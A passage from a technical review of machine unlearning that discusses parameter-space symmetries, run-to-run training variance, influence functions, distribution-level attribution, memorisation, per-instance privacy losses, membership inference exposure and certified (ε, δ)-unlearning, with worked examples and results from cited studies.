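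f(x) = 2φ(1·x) + 5φ(3·x)

With the incoming weights listed first, the parameters are (1, 3, 2, 5). Swapping the two units gives (3, 1, 5, 2) and leaves the output unchanged, because it only reorders the sum. The Euclidean distance between the two vectors is

√((1 − 3)² + (3 − 1)² + (2 − 5)² + (5 − 2)²) = √26 ≈ 5.1

Changing only the last weight, from 5 to 4.9, moves the parameters by 0.1 but changes the output wherever the second unit is active. The smaller change in parameters therefore produces the larger change in behaviour.

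The number of equivalent vectors grows quickly with the number of units, and a layer with ten units already has 3,628,800 possible orderings. If φ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, doubling a unit's incoming weight and halving its outgoing weight also leaves the output unchanged.

Reordering the units of one network to match the other as closely as possible before measuring the distance partly solves this problem. In the example, it reduces the distance to zero. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of alignment and cites earlier work in which independently trained networks lay in the same low-loss region once aligned. Networks in the same region can still be some distance apart, and alignment can't show how much of that distance a deletion caused.

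### How much training varies from run to run

Two runs on the same data can differ in their initial parameters, the order of the data, the random cropping or flipping of images, and small rounding differences in the hardware. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, measured how much such runs vary by training 60,000 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with identical settings. After 64 epochs, their average test accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points.

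Individual predictions varied far more than overall accuracy. One test image was classified correctly by 36.2% of the networks and another by 60.7%. Both were classified correctly by 21.83%, almost exactly the 21.97% expected if the two errors were independent. Such errors average out over thousands of images, so overall accuracy is stable, but it is too coarse to show the effect of deleting one record. The prediction on the deleted record is more sensitive to the deletion, but a single retrained network might get it wrong by chance.

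Very small changes can produce all of this variation. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, changed a single bit of the initial parameters and found that predictions differed as much as those from unrelated runs. When Jordan changed one weight by 0.1%, the resulting networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks trained from different seeds. The result depended on how long the networks were trained.

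This sensitivity may explain why earlier studies disagree about whether initialisation or data order matters more. Fixing one source of randomness has little effect if any remaining source is enough to lead training to a different solution.

Deleting a training point is a small change to training, and small changes can lead a network to a different low-loss region. Kwok and colleagues trained a network for some time, made two copies, slightly altered one, and finished training both with identical data order and no other randomness. Altering a single weight early in training reliably led the copies to different low-loss regions, but the same alteration made later did not. They detected different regions by measuring the barrier, the largest rise in loss along the straight line between the two final networks. In another version, they altered the copy with a rescaled gradient step on an extra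 batch, which is close to the reverse of a deletion.

Coupled runs therefore remove the outside randomness but not the network's own sensitivity. If a deleted point first appears early in training, the final gap between the coupled runs may be large yet a poor measure of that point's influence. This fits the results from MAGIC, whose derivatives often became reliable only when the calculation started a few hundred steps into training. Wider or shallower networks and a slower initial increase in the learning rate made training more stable, but did not eliminate the sensitivity near initialisation.

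### What influence functions estimate in a neural network

For logistic regression, influence functions predict the effect of deleting single points almost perfectly. In one test, the predicted changes in test loss had a correlation of 0.999 with the changes after retraining. For a small neural network, the correlation was 0.03. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the disagreement into five parts:

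- **Warm-start gap:** retraining starts from the initial parameters, while the influence function describes a change near the trained ones.
- **Proximity gap:** damping adds a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters.
- **Non-convergence gap:** training usually stops before reaching a minimum, so further training would move the parameters even without a deletion.
- **Linearisation error:** the influence function extrapolates from a first-order approximation.
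- **Solver error:** the software only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian.

A model with two parameters shows the warm-start gap. Let point A have loss ½(θ_1 − 1)² and point B have loss ½(θ_2 − 1)². Gradient descent on both points from (0, 0) reaches (1, 1). On A alone, it reaches (1, 0), because A's loss does not depend on θ_2. But if it starts from (1, 1) on A alone, it stays there, since A's loss is already zero. The influence function also predicts no change from deleting B, because the gradient of B's loss is zero at (1, 1). Both methods therefore miss the change in θ_2 from 1 to 0 that retraining from (0, 0) produces.

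Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training points, one at a time, and measured each part by how much it changed the network's outputs on the training data. The first three parts dominated in every kind of neural network they tried, and linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller for most networks. In a small language model, the largest part came from stopping training early.

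Influence functions were much better at approximating the solution of a different problem, which the paper names the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For a deleted point z, it is the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σ D_i(θ, θ̂) − (1/n)ℓ_z(θ) + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖²

Here D_i measures how far the prediction on training point i has moved from the original model's prediction, and μ is the damping. The solution raises the loss on the deleted point while keeping the parameters and the predictions on the training data close to the original ones. The table gives the correlation between influence estimates and each of three versions of the actual change in test loss, for networks trained on a tenth of MNIST.

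| Network | Retraining from the initial parameters | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 deletions, unrelated quantities can easily have a correlation of 0.4 in either direction, so the differences within the first two columns mean little. The high values in the last column are much harder to attribute to chance.

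The PBRF is good enough for finding mislabelled examples, but it is the wrong target for unlearning. Retraining without a photograph may make the model worse on similar photographs in the retain set. The PBRF penalises such changes, so it tends to preserve what the model learned about the similar photographs from the deleted one.

Influence functions might still identify the right training data even if they misjudge the effect of removing it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of this in *Under the Influence*. They removed sentences with a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction, from a corpus, then trained one GPT-2-type language model on the full corpus and another on the filtered one. For the main test, they kept only questions that the first model answered correctly and the second did not, which suggests that the removed sentences mattered. The corpora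 ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (word fragments).

For each question, they ranked about five million training sentences and checked how many of the top ten had the property. Each training sentence's score was its influence on a correct sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", minus its influence on a nearly identical incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt herself". They compared three approximations of the Hessian, including Kronecker-factored curvature.

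In the largest models, the best result was 86% for sentences like "There are few cars". It was at most 51% for two other constructions and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". Ordinary keyword search found the reflexives perfectly. For facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of the fact.

Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" also links "boy" to a masculine pronoun. On average, influence functions found useful training data, but a forget set compiled with them would miss much of what it should contain. The test measured how well the methods retrieve sentences, so it provides no evidence about the size of the parameter shift.

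### Comparing distributions of models

Randomness in training may be another, simpler cause of the low correlations with retraining. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that a method can predict the effect of a deletion correctly and still seem to fail, because the noise in a single run hides the effect. They trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete, then deleted single training points and retrained with many random seeds. The outputs on a test example varied so much between seeds that the distributions for different deletions overlapped almost completely.

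Predictions from unrolled differentiation had almost no correlation with the outputs of individual retrained networks, but the correlation between the average prediction and the average output over hundreds of seeds approached 90%. The seeds for the original and retrained networks were chosen independently, so the runs did not have to be coupled.

A simple calculation gives the same pattern. Suppose that different deletions change the average output by amounts whose standard deviation is a tenth of the run-to-run standard deviation. If someone predicts these averages perfectly and compares them with averages over m actual runs, the expected correlation is about

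1/√(1 + 100/m)

This is 0.10 for a single run, 0.71 for 100 runs and 0.89 for 400.

Noise and the gaps that Bae and colleagues identified can occur together. Averaging over seeds removes the noise but leaves any systematic error, such as the influence function's failure to predict the movement of θ_2 in the two-parameter example. A disagreement that remains after averaging over hundreds of seeds is therefore much stronger evidence against a method than a low correlation with single runs.

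Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose defining a point's influence as the difference between two distributions of an output, one over training runs on all the data and the other over runs without the point. The difference can be in the mean, the variance or the whole shape. For the shape, they use the Wasserstein distance. With equal numbers of runs, this is the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of outputs after sorting each set and pairing them in order.

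Suppose three runs on all the data give outputs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and three runs without one training point give 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 in both cases, so the deletion seems to have no effect on average. The Wasserstein distance between the two sets of outputs is √((0.04 + 0 + 0.04)/3) ≈ 0.16, because the outputs are more spread out without the point.

The choice of measure affects which subsets of the training data rank as most influential. In experiments with small networks, random subsets were removed and ranked by their influence under each measure. The top tenth by change in mean shared about half its members with the top tenth by Wasserstein distance, but only 8% to 11% with the top tenth by change in variance, which is about what chance would produce.

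The same paper argues that influence functions already estimate how a deletion changes the distribution of trained models, even when the loss is not convex. Each training run has its own derivative of the final parameters with respect to the deleted point's weight. If the learning rate shrinks suitably and training converges to a local minimum, this derivative converges to the influence function at that minimum, plus a component in flat directions that the influence function leaves out. Adding the change estimated by the influence function to each trained model's parameters should therefore give approximate samples from the distribution of retrained models.

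The proof also requires, among other conditions, that the deleted point's gradient has no component in the flat directions of the loss. In the concrete experiment, the correlation between the two kinds of prediction reached about 90% late in training, and the flat directions had almost no effect on the outputs.

A second argument assumes that trained models are random draws with probability density proportional to e^(−βL(θ)). When β is large, nearly all draws have a loss close to the minimum. In the limit of large β, shifting each model's parameters by its influence function matches the distribution for a slightly reweighted loss at least as well as any other smooth shift of the same small scale.

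Both arguments concern a slight reduction in a point's weight, but a deletion reduces the weight to zero. In the two-parameter example, sufficiently long training brings θ_2 to 1 as long as point B has any positive weight, so the derivative is zero and the influence function predicts no change in the distribution. At weight zero, θ_2 keeps its random initial value, so the distribution does change. The influence function misses this change entirely, as it did for a single model.

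### Comparing outputs instead of parameters

For a network with a million parameters, the distribution of trained models has a million dimensions, so a few hundred runs are far too few to estimate it. Researchers therefore usually compare the models' outputs instead. For example, *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) applies a statistical test to the outputs of networks trained from different seeds.

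Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, designed a score of this kind for unlearning, KLoM, short for KL divergence of margins. The margin measures how strongly a classifier favours the correct class over the others. To calculate the score, they took 100 unlearned models and 100 retrained models and recorded the margin of each on an input x. If P_R is the distribution of margins among the retrained models and P_U the distribution among the unlearned ones, then

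KLoM(x) = Σ P_R(m) log(P_R(m)/P_U(m))

where the sum runs over the possible margins m. A score of zero means that the distributions are identical. If both are normal with the same standard deviation, the score is half the squared difference between their means, measured in standard deviations. Means two standard deviations apart give a score of 2, and means 0.1 apart give 0.005.

They calculated the score for inputs from the forget set, the retain set and new data, and reported the average and the 95th percentile. On two image datasets, several earlier unlearning methods often scored worse overall than leaving the model unchanged. Many of these methods raise the loss on the deleted points without an estimate of how high it would be after retraining. Different points reach the right loss at different times, so no single stopping time works for all of them.

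Comparing outputs avoids the symmetry problem, since swapping hidden units does not change the margins. It also accounts for run-to-run variation, because each side of the comparison contains many runs. A method that turns the model into a random classifier scores badly, although it can pass a test that only compares the model's behaviour on deleted and unseen points.

The main drawback of judging unlearning by a model's outputs is that they can look right while the parameters still contain the deleted data. For example, DM-Direct, a method from Georgiev and colleagues, estimates how much the deleted points contributed to each output and subtracts that amount, without changing the parameters. Its margins closely match those of retrained models, yet its verification error is as large as with no unlearning. Georgiev and colleagues note that privacy may require deleting the original model, so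 they use the corrected outputs as targets for further training, which does change the parameters.

The score also depends on which inputs are used to calculate it. Georgiev and colleagues deleted five of the 100 training points for a linear model with 400 parameters. Less than 0.01% of the resulting parameter shift lay in the directions spanned by the retained inputs, so the outputs on those inputs hardly changed. Training the model to match the retrained model's outputs on the retained points alone barely moved its parameters towards the retrained ones, but the method converged when the deleted points were included. A score calculated only on the retain set could therefore be nearly perfect for a model that had unlearned nothing. KLoM also considers one input at a time, so it could miss traces that appear only in a combination of outputs.

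### Results that depend on the original model

Randomness also affects the model from which unlearning starts. Researchers often train one model, apply an unlearning method to it between three and ten times, and report the spread of the results. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limitation of Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, show what this leaves out. If Z is a result such as accuracy on the forget set, and S is the seed used to train the original model, the total variance is

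var(Z) = var(E[Z | S]) + E[var(Z | S)]

The first term is the variation between original models, and the second is the average variation between repeated attempts to unlearn from the same model. Experiments with one original model cannot estimate the first term, and they estimate the second from that model alone, whose variation may be above or below the average.

The problem is worst for deterministic methods, because repeating them on the same model always gives the same result. Suppose such a method leaves 2% accuracy on the forget set for one original model and 30% for another. Repeating the evaluation on only the first model would give 2% every time, with no variation.

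Lanyon and colleagues trained eleven ResNet-18 networks from different seeds and removed whole classes of images from each. Two deterministic methods, selective synaptic dampening and its loss-free variant, were especially sensitive to the training seed. For each dataset, they compared only one set of single-seed results with one set of multiple-seed results, so the study shows that the seed matters but gives only a rough idea of how much.

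Testing an unlearning method with many seeds gives a better assessment of it, but an operator has to delete data from one particular model. Because results vary between seeds, a method that works well on average could still fail on that model.

### Measurements in language models

Training a language model a hundred times usually takes too much compute, so most recent evidence comes from single runs. Sindlinger and colleagues used one seed, and estimate that reproducing their experiments would take about 730 GPU-hours, even though their models are tiny by current standards. A hundred seeds would take roughly 73,000 GPU-hours. They note that influence functions are sensitive to the randomness of training.

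Their pairs of full and filtered models still directly measure the effect of excluding a large forget set from training. With 5.6 billion tokens, removing sentences with words such as "anymore" and "ever" in negative contexts lowered accuracy on that construction from 86% to 54%, where guessing would give 50%. An effect this large is unlikely to be due to the seed. For reflexives, filtering raised accuracy by 3.6 points in one of the two smallest models and lowered it by 2.7 in the other, and changes of this size could be run-to-run variation.

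The results for facts show why a control run would help. The corpus contained enough evidence for 601 of the tested facts. The full model had learned 52 of these that the filtered model got wrong. But the filtered model's overall accuracy was only 3.7 percentage points lower, or about 22 facts, so it must have learned about 30 facts that the full model had not. For models trained on Wikipedia, the same calculation gives 261 facts lost and about 158 gained.

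Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the removal of competing answers. For instance, a model trained on fewer sentences about Warsaw may be more likely to name Prague as the Czech capital. But the two models were also trained on their data in different orders, and even two models trained on the same corpus would probably give different answers about some facts. Training a second model on the full corpus would show how many of the losses and gains to expect without any deletion.

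Researchers have mostly tested influence functions on larger models without retraining, by checking whether they find relevant documents. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. Such rankings may also not carry over to another training run. In arithmetic experiments on small models by Lee and colleagues, the rankings from runs with different random seeds or settings were almost unrelated.

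Fine-tuning, which continues training from an existing model, is more promising. It takes less compute, and all runs can start from the same pretrained parameters. Kwok and colleagues found pretrained networks to be orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones, so the effect of deleting fine-tuning data should be easier to detect. But stability varied greatly between tasks, and more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable. Jordan had earlier found little real difference in quality between fine-tuning runs of the smaller version of BERT, but substantial differences for the larger one. Run-to-run variation therefore has to be measured for each model and task.

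KLoM would need more work before it could serve this purpose. Georgiev and colleagues developed it for classifiers with few classes, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every position. They expect that extending their unlearning method directly to so many outputs would take a lot of computation. As with images, a model retrained without the deleted text may still predict some of it correctly. In an online summary of the work, Georgiev, Park and colleagues give the example of ordinary sentences in the Harry Potter books, which may be predictable because they resemble text from elsewhere.

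## Why some training points move a model more than others

In linear regression, the shift from deleting a point depends on the point's residual and its leverage. Both have counterparts in a neural network. Most classifiers end in a linear layer, which applies weights to a vector of features φ_i that the earlier layers compute from example i. With two classes, the gradient of the loss with respect to these weights is

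(p_i − y_i)φ_i

where y_i is the label, 0 or 1, and p_i is the predicted probability of a 1. The factor p_i − y_i plays the part of the residual and is large when the network predicts the label badly, as it often does when the label is wrong. Leverage is high when few other examples have features like φ_i.

A training example has more influence on a model when its label is wrong, and less when the data contains many similar examples. Suppose ten examples have identical features and the model predicts the mean of their labels. Nine have the label 0 and one has the label 1 by mistake, so the prediction is 0.1. Deleting the mislabelled example moves the prediction by 0.1, while deleting one of the others moves it by only 0.011. If there were 99 correctly labelled examples instead of nine, deleting the mislabelled one would move the prediction by only 0.01.

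The timing of a gradient matters too. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, calculate a separate sensitivity for each training point. They study gradient descent on the whole training set, with a learning rate η that multiplies the gradient of the summed loss. At step t, point i adds at most η‖∇ℓ_i(θ_t)‖ to the gap between coupled runs with and without it. Each later step multiplies the gap by at most c, which is 1 for a convex loss and below 1 for a strongly convex one, if η is small enough. After T steps, numbered from 0, the gap is therefore at most

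Σ_t c^(T−1−t) η‖∇ℓ_i(θ_t)‖

If c = 0.99, a gradient 100 steps before the end counts for 37% as much as one of the same size at the last step, and a gradient 500 steps before the end counts for less than 1%. Points whose gradients are still large late in training therefore matter most. Benarroch and colleagues found that the noise needed to certify a deletion varied about tenfold between points. Early gradients may matter more in neural networks, where later steps can widen the gap.

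### Memorised and entangled forget sets

A network memorises an example if it predicts the label correctly only because the example was in its training data. Vitaly Feldman's memorisation score measures this as the probability that a network trained on all the data classifies the example correctly, minus the probability that a network trained without the example does. If all networks trained with a photograph classify it correctly, but only 30% of those trained without it do, the photograph's score is 0.7. Similarly, in linear regression, the prediction at a high-leverage point depends heavily on that point's own label.

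*What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2024) tested whether memorised examples are harder to unlearn. For a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10, the experiment used three forget sets of 3,000 images each: those with the lowest memorisation scores, those with scores closest to 0.5 and those with the highest scores. The evaluation compared the unlearned model's accuracy with the retrained model's on the forget set, the retain set and test data. Subtracting each difference from 1 and multiplying the results gives the overall score, which is 1 for a perfect match.

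| | Least memorised | Medium | Most memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model's accuracy on the forget set | 99.7% | 73.6% | 23.4% |
| Score with no unlearning | 0.988 | 0.723 | 0.231 |
| Score with fine-tuning | 0.933 | 0.884 | 0.760 |
| Score with NegGrad+ | 0.965 | 0.831 | 0.661 |
| Score with SalUn | 0.774 | 0.758 | 0.886 |
| Score with random labels | 0.709 | 0.548 | 0.877 |

Fine-tuning continues training on the retain set, and NegGrad+ also raises the loss on the forget set. Both did worse as memorisation increased. The scores with no unlearning follow almost directly from the definition of memorisation, because the original model classifies every forget set perfectly and the retrained model fails on the memorised images.

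SalUn and random labelling train the network on wrong labels for the forget set, and they did best on the most memorised images. On the least memorised images, SalUn reduced accuracy to 81%, whereas a model retrained without them got 99.7% right. On that set, no method did better than leaving the model unchanged.

Zhao and colleagues split a mixed forget set by memorisation. They did nothing about the least memorised third, fine-tuned the model to remove the middle third and used SalUn for the most memorised third. This scored 0.965, while the best of the four methods they applied to the whole set at once scored 0.849. Splitting the set at random usually made the results worse. Computing memorisation scores requires retraining many networks, but the network's average confidence in the correct label during training was a good substitute. Its rank correlation with memorisation was −0.80 on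 CIFAR-10 and −0.91 on CIFAR-100.

They also found that unlearning is harder when the forget and retain sets are entangled, meaning that the network gives them similar features. They measured entanglement as the spread of the features within each set relative to the distance between the two sets' averages. From the least to the most entangled of three forget sets, the score for fine-tuning fell from 0.952 to 0.908 and the score for random labels from 0.767 to 0.443. They argue that this happens because teaching the network a wrong label for one image also changes its predictions for similar images in the retain set.

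The evidence for entanglement is weaker than for memorisation, because the more entangled sets were also more memorised. As entanglement increased, the sets' average memorisation score rose from 0.08 to 0.39, and the retrained model's accuracy on them fell from 95% to 77%. Zhao and colleagues show that the two properties are distinct, but this experiment doesn't separate how much each contributed to the difficulty. The scores also compare only accuracy, so they provide no evidence about verification error.

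### Privacy losses for individual points

Gradients recorded during training can also predict how hard a point will be to unlearn. Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, start from a form of training that adds normally distributed noise to every gradient. Training with and without a point then gives two distributions of parameters, P and Q. They measure the difference with the Rényi divergence of order α > 1:

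D_α(P‖Q) = log E_Q[(P/Q)^α] / (α − 1)

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows when P makes some outcomes much more likely than Q does. A bound on it implies an (ε, δ) guarantee.

For a single step that uses the whole training set, deleting a point moves the centre of the noisy gradient by the length of the point's gradient, ‖g‖. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the divergence is α‖g‖²/(2σ²). With α = 2 and σ = 0.1, a gradient of length 0.05 gives 0.25 and one of length 0.1 gives 1. The per-instance privacy loss adds up such terms over all training steps, adjusted for the chance that a random batch leaves the point out. Sepahvand and colleagues prove that this sum is an upper bound on the divergence between training with and without the point. Ordinary differential privacy uses one worst-case bound for every point, even those whose gradients are always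 small.

To unlearn a point, the method continues noisy training on the retain set. In the analysis, each step shrinks the initial divergence by a constant factor, so the number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of the point's privacy loss. If 100 steps halve the divergence, a point with 16 times the privacy loss needs about 400 more steps. Part of the bound on the divergence does not shrink, because the original training stopped before the distribution of parameters had settled.

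They tested the prediction on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They estimated privacy losses from gradient lengths at 35 checkpoints in one training run, ranked the training points by these estimates, and chose five forget sets of 1,000 points each from evenly spaced positions in the ranking. They then measured how long fine-tuning took to bring accuracy on the forget set, or the result of a membership inference attack, within 5% of the retrained model's value. Averaged over ten runs, forget sets with higher privacy losses took longer. The same was true for ordinary training without added noise, for a small vision transformer, and for a version of fine-tuning that pushes many parameters towards zero.

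The experiments support using privacy losses to rank large groups of points. They don't show that the formula can predict the number of steps for a single point, because its constants are unknown and each result is an average over 1,000 points. For training without added noise, Sepahvand and colleagues had to assume a small value of σ. On SVHN, the rankings for σ = 0.01 and σ = 0.001 had a correlation of 0.70, and rankings for smaller values agreed almost perfectly.

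The theorem about the number of steps covers only the deletion of a single point. A bound calculated for whole groups was around 600 million for all five forget sets, which is far too large to guarantee anything and doesn't distinguish one set from another. Finding a tight bound for groups remains an open problem.

The average length of a point's gradient during training was the best substitute for its privacy loss. The confidence measure from Zhao and colleagues also correlated strongly with privacy loss, but the points with the highest privacy losses took longer to unlearn than those the confidence measure picked out. Both measures are available before unlearning starts. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) points out that other indicators of difficulty, such as the number of unlearning steps, are known only afterwards.

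The loss barrier between the original and retrained models was also higher for points with high privacy losses, even after the models' hidden units were aligned. Fine-tuning reduced this barrier to about the level between two independently retrained models.

### Training a network to depend on its data more evenly

An operator could also try to prevent a few points from becoming so influential. *On the Misalignment Between Data Learnability and Forgettability in Machine Unlearning* (Pan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) defines a point's Unlearning Gradient Sensitivity as ‖H⁻¹g_i‖, which is n times the length of the parameter shift that the influence function predicts for deleting the point. The paper's method, Dual-Aware Training, divides each sensitivity by the average and adds the variance of the results to the training loss as a penalty. A second penalty discourages differences between how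 readily the network learns each point and how strongly the point affects the parameters.

| Dataset | Unlearning time, ordinary training | Unlearning time, Dual-Aware Training | Accuracy, ordinary and Dual-Aware | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.84 s | 1.04 s | 93.1% and 93.0% | 7.6% |
| IMDB | 0.90 s | 0.30 s | 89.0% and 88.9% | 4.3% |
| MNIST | 0.71 s | 0.20 s | 99.1% and 99.1% | 3.9% |

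On CIFAR-10, the variance of the sensitivities fell by 54%. The method divides the sensitivities by their average before computing the variance, so this drop shows that they became more even, but not that deleting a typical point moved the parameters less.

The method's published formula for estimating H⁻¹g_i also has a flaw. It multiplies the gradient g_i by the average of vvᵀ over random vectors v with independent standard normal entries. That average approaches the identity matrix, so the estimate approaches g_i, without the inverse Hessian. If the software follows the formula, the penalty makes gradient lengths more equal, not predicted parameter shifts. It might still speed up unlearning, since gradient lengths predicted difficulty well in experiments by Sepahvand and colleagues.

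Pan and colleagues measured only a weak and inconsistent relationship between how easily a network learns a point and how hard that point is to delete, with rank correlations of about 0.2 or less in either direction. They still conclude that the most easily learned points are often the hardest to delete.

### Skipping points with negligible influence

If leaving the model unchanged is nearly right for some points, an operator could save computation by not unlearning them. In *When unlearning is free*, Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose estimating the influence of every training point, removing the lowest-ranked points from both the forget and retain sets, and running an existing unlearning method on the rest.

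They first checked that such points exist by retraining networks without them. Using the best of their estimates, they could leave out about 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, or 8,000 examples from the question-answering dataset SQuAD, and the retrained network still predicted the missing examples almost as well. Applying the idea to leading methods from a 2023 unlearning competition reduced running time by up to about 50% with little change in accuracy. Some of the saving came from training on fewer retained points, which has no bearing on whether the deleted ones were unlearned.

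A membership inference attack on the forget set was right 50.9% of the time after ordinary unlearning with the top-ranked method, and 50.7% of the time when unlearning skipped forget-set points that ranked in the bottom 60% of the training data. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The published comparison has no figure for the model before unlearning, so we can't tell how much better the attack would do if unlearning had failed. An average over the forget set can also hide a few exposed records.

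Effects that are negligible one at a time can add up. In the earlier example with two copies of the point (4, 8), deleting one copy hardly changes the slope, but deleting both nearly halves it. An operator who judged each deletion request separately might skip unlearning for both. Similarly, in the retraining experiments, accuracy on the missing images fell quickly once Kleiman and colleagues left out too many. Their error bound grows with the square of the share of training data in the forget set, so a forget set ten times as large allows an error a hundred times as large. The bound also assumes a strictly convex loss, which neural networks do not have.

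The influence estimates may be wrong too. In the retraining experiments, estimates of a point's influence on its own prediction identified negligible points more reliably than estimates of its influence on test images. Kleiman and colleagues still used estimated influence on test images to choose which points to skip in the unlearning experiments. They could not skip as many points on CIFAR-100, which has fewer images per class, so a threshold that works for one dataset may be unsafe for another.

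A legal duty to erase a record may not depend on how much the record influenced the model. Someone can withdraw consent for the use of a record that barely affected the model. The operator would still have to delete the record from the stored dataset, or the next training run would use it again. A regulator might accept that the existing model retains nothing meaningful about the person, but the operator would need evidence about that particular record.

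### Predicting exposure to membership inference

The strongest membership inference attacks give evidence about individual records, but they are expensive. LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack, trains many shadow models on random parts of the data and compares a record's loss in models trained with and without it. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, estimate this difference in loss from a single trained model. The influence function and the Newton step give these estimates of how much the loss on point i rises when it is deleted:

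influence function: g_iᵀ(nH)⁻¹g_i

Newton step: g_iᵀ(nH − ∇²ℓ_i)⁻¹g_i

In linear and logistic regression, the second equals the first divided by 1 − h_i, where h_i is the leverage. The earlier regression example, with four points at (1, 1) and one at (4, 8), shows why the training loss alone is a poor guide:

| | A point at (1, 1) | The point at (4, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Loss before deletion | 0.32 | 0.32 |
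| Actual rise in loss after deletion | 0.035 | 7.68 |
| Newton-step estimate | 0.034 | 2.56 |
| Influence function estimate | 0.032 | 0.51 |

Both points have the same training loss, but deleting the second raises its own loss about 220 times as much. The Newton step predicts the new parameters exactly here, but it underestimates the rise in loss because it assumes the loss changes linearly between the old and new parameters. It still ranks the two points correctly.

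For linear regression with normally distributed inputs, Dorseuil and colleagues prove that the expected rise is largest for points with unusual inputs and outputs that even the true model would predict badly. For a given point, the expected rise shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the size of the dataset. For neural networks, they apply the formulas only to the last layer, using the features that feed into it.

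The estimates were tested in eight settings. In each, 200 shadow models were trained to identify the 1% of training points most exposed to LiRA, a membership inference attack. Each estimate was then scored by the percentage of these points that fell in its top 5%. A random ranking would place 5% of them there on average.

| Data and model | Training loss | Gradient length | Newton-step estimate |
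|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small image network | 54% | 37% | 63% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 24% | 12% | 37% |
| Blood cell images, linear layer on fixed features | 74% | 82% | 90% |
| California house prices, neural network | 52% | 23% | 75% |
| California house prices, ridge regression | 12% | 12% | 13% |
| Film review sentences, fully trained BERT | 28% | 5% | 29% |
| Film review sentences, linear layer on BERT | 11% | 7% | 8% |
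| Building energy use, neural network | 13% | 15% | 33% |

The Newton-step estimate beat the training loss in seven of the eight settings, though only narrowly in two of them. The influence function did about as well, probably because most points have low leverage. The energy result is very uncertain because it is based on only about seven exposed points. Gradient length did worse than the training loss in most settings, although it predicted unlearning time well in experiments by Sepahvand and colleagues. They averaged it over training and compared large groups of points, whereas this test used the final model and tried to identify the most exposed individual points.

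Scoring every point this way was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than training the shadow models. The estimates were less successful at finding the points most exposed to other attacks, particularly in regression. Using all the network's layers was slower and gave worse results than using only the last one.

An auditor could use these scores to decide which records to test more thoroughly, but a low score doesn't prove that a record is safe. On CIFAR-100, the estimate missed nearly two thirds of the most exposed points. Removing the most exposed records before training often causes others to become exposed, which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues named the privacy onion effect in 2022. A record that seemed safe when the model was first trained may therefore need to be reassessed after other people's records are deleted.

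## Using sensitivity to certify a deletion

A membership inference attack can show that a deletion left traces, but it can't rule them out, because a better attack might find traces it missed. A certificate limits what any test could find in the unlearned model, including tests not yet invented. Most certificates combine an upper bound on the parameter shift, called the sensitivity, with enough random noise to hide a shift of that size.

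### (ε, δ)-unlearning and its two reference models

Let P_U(W) be the probability that the unlearned model's parameters fall in a set W, and P_V(W) the same probability for a reference model that never used the forget set. A procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every W,

P_U(W) ≤ e^ε P_V(W) + δ and P_V(W) ≤ e^ε P_U(W) + δ

This must hold for every training set and every forget set up to a stated size k. Any test for traces of deleted data raises an alarm when the parameters fall in some set W. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, e^ε is about 1.65, so a test that raises false alarms on 1% of reference models can raise an alarm on at most 1.65% of unlearned ones. With ε = 5, e^ε is about 148, and the same test could detect every unlearned model without violating the guarantee.

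Differential privacy uses the same inequalities to compare training with and without any one record. A differentially private model therefore satisfies the unlearning guarantee for any single record without a deletion step, but it is usually much less accurate than a non-private one.

Researchers use two different reference models. Antonio Ginart and colleagues, who introduced the probabilistic definition in 2019, chose a model retrained from scratch on the retain set. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) uses the same reference model and calls the guarantee certified removal. With this reference model, training must be random. In the five-number example, the retrained mean is always exactly 5, so anyone could tell it from an unlearned mean that contains noise. The operator therefore has to add noise to every training run, which makes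 the model less accurate even if nobody ever requests a deletion.

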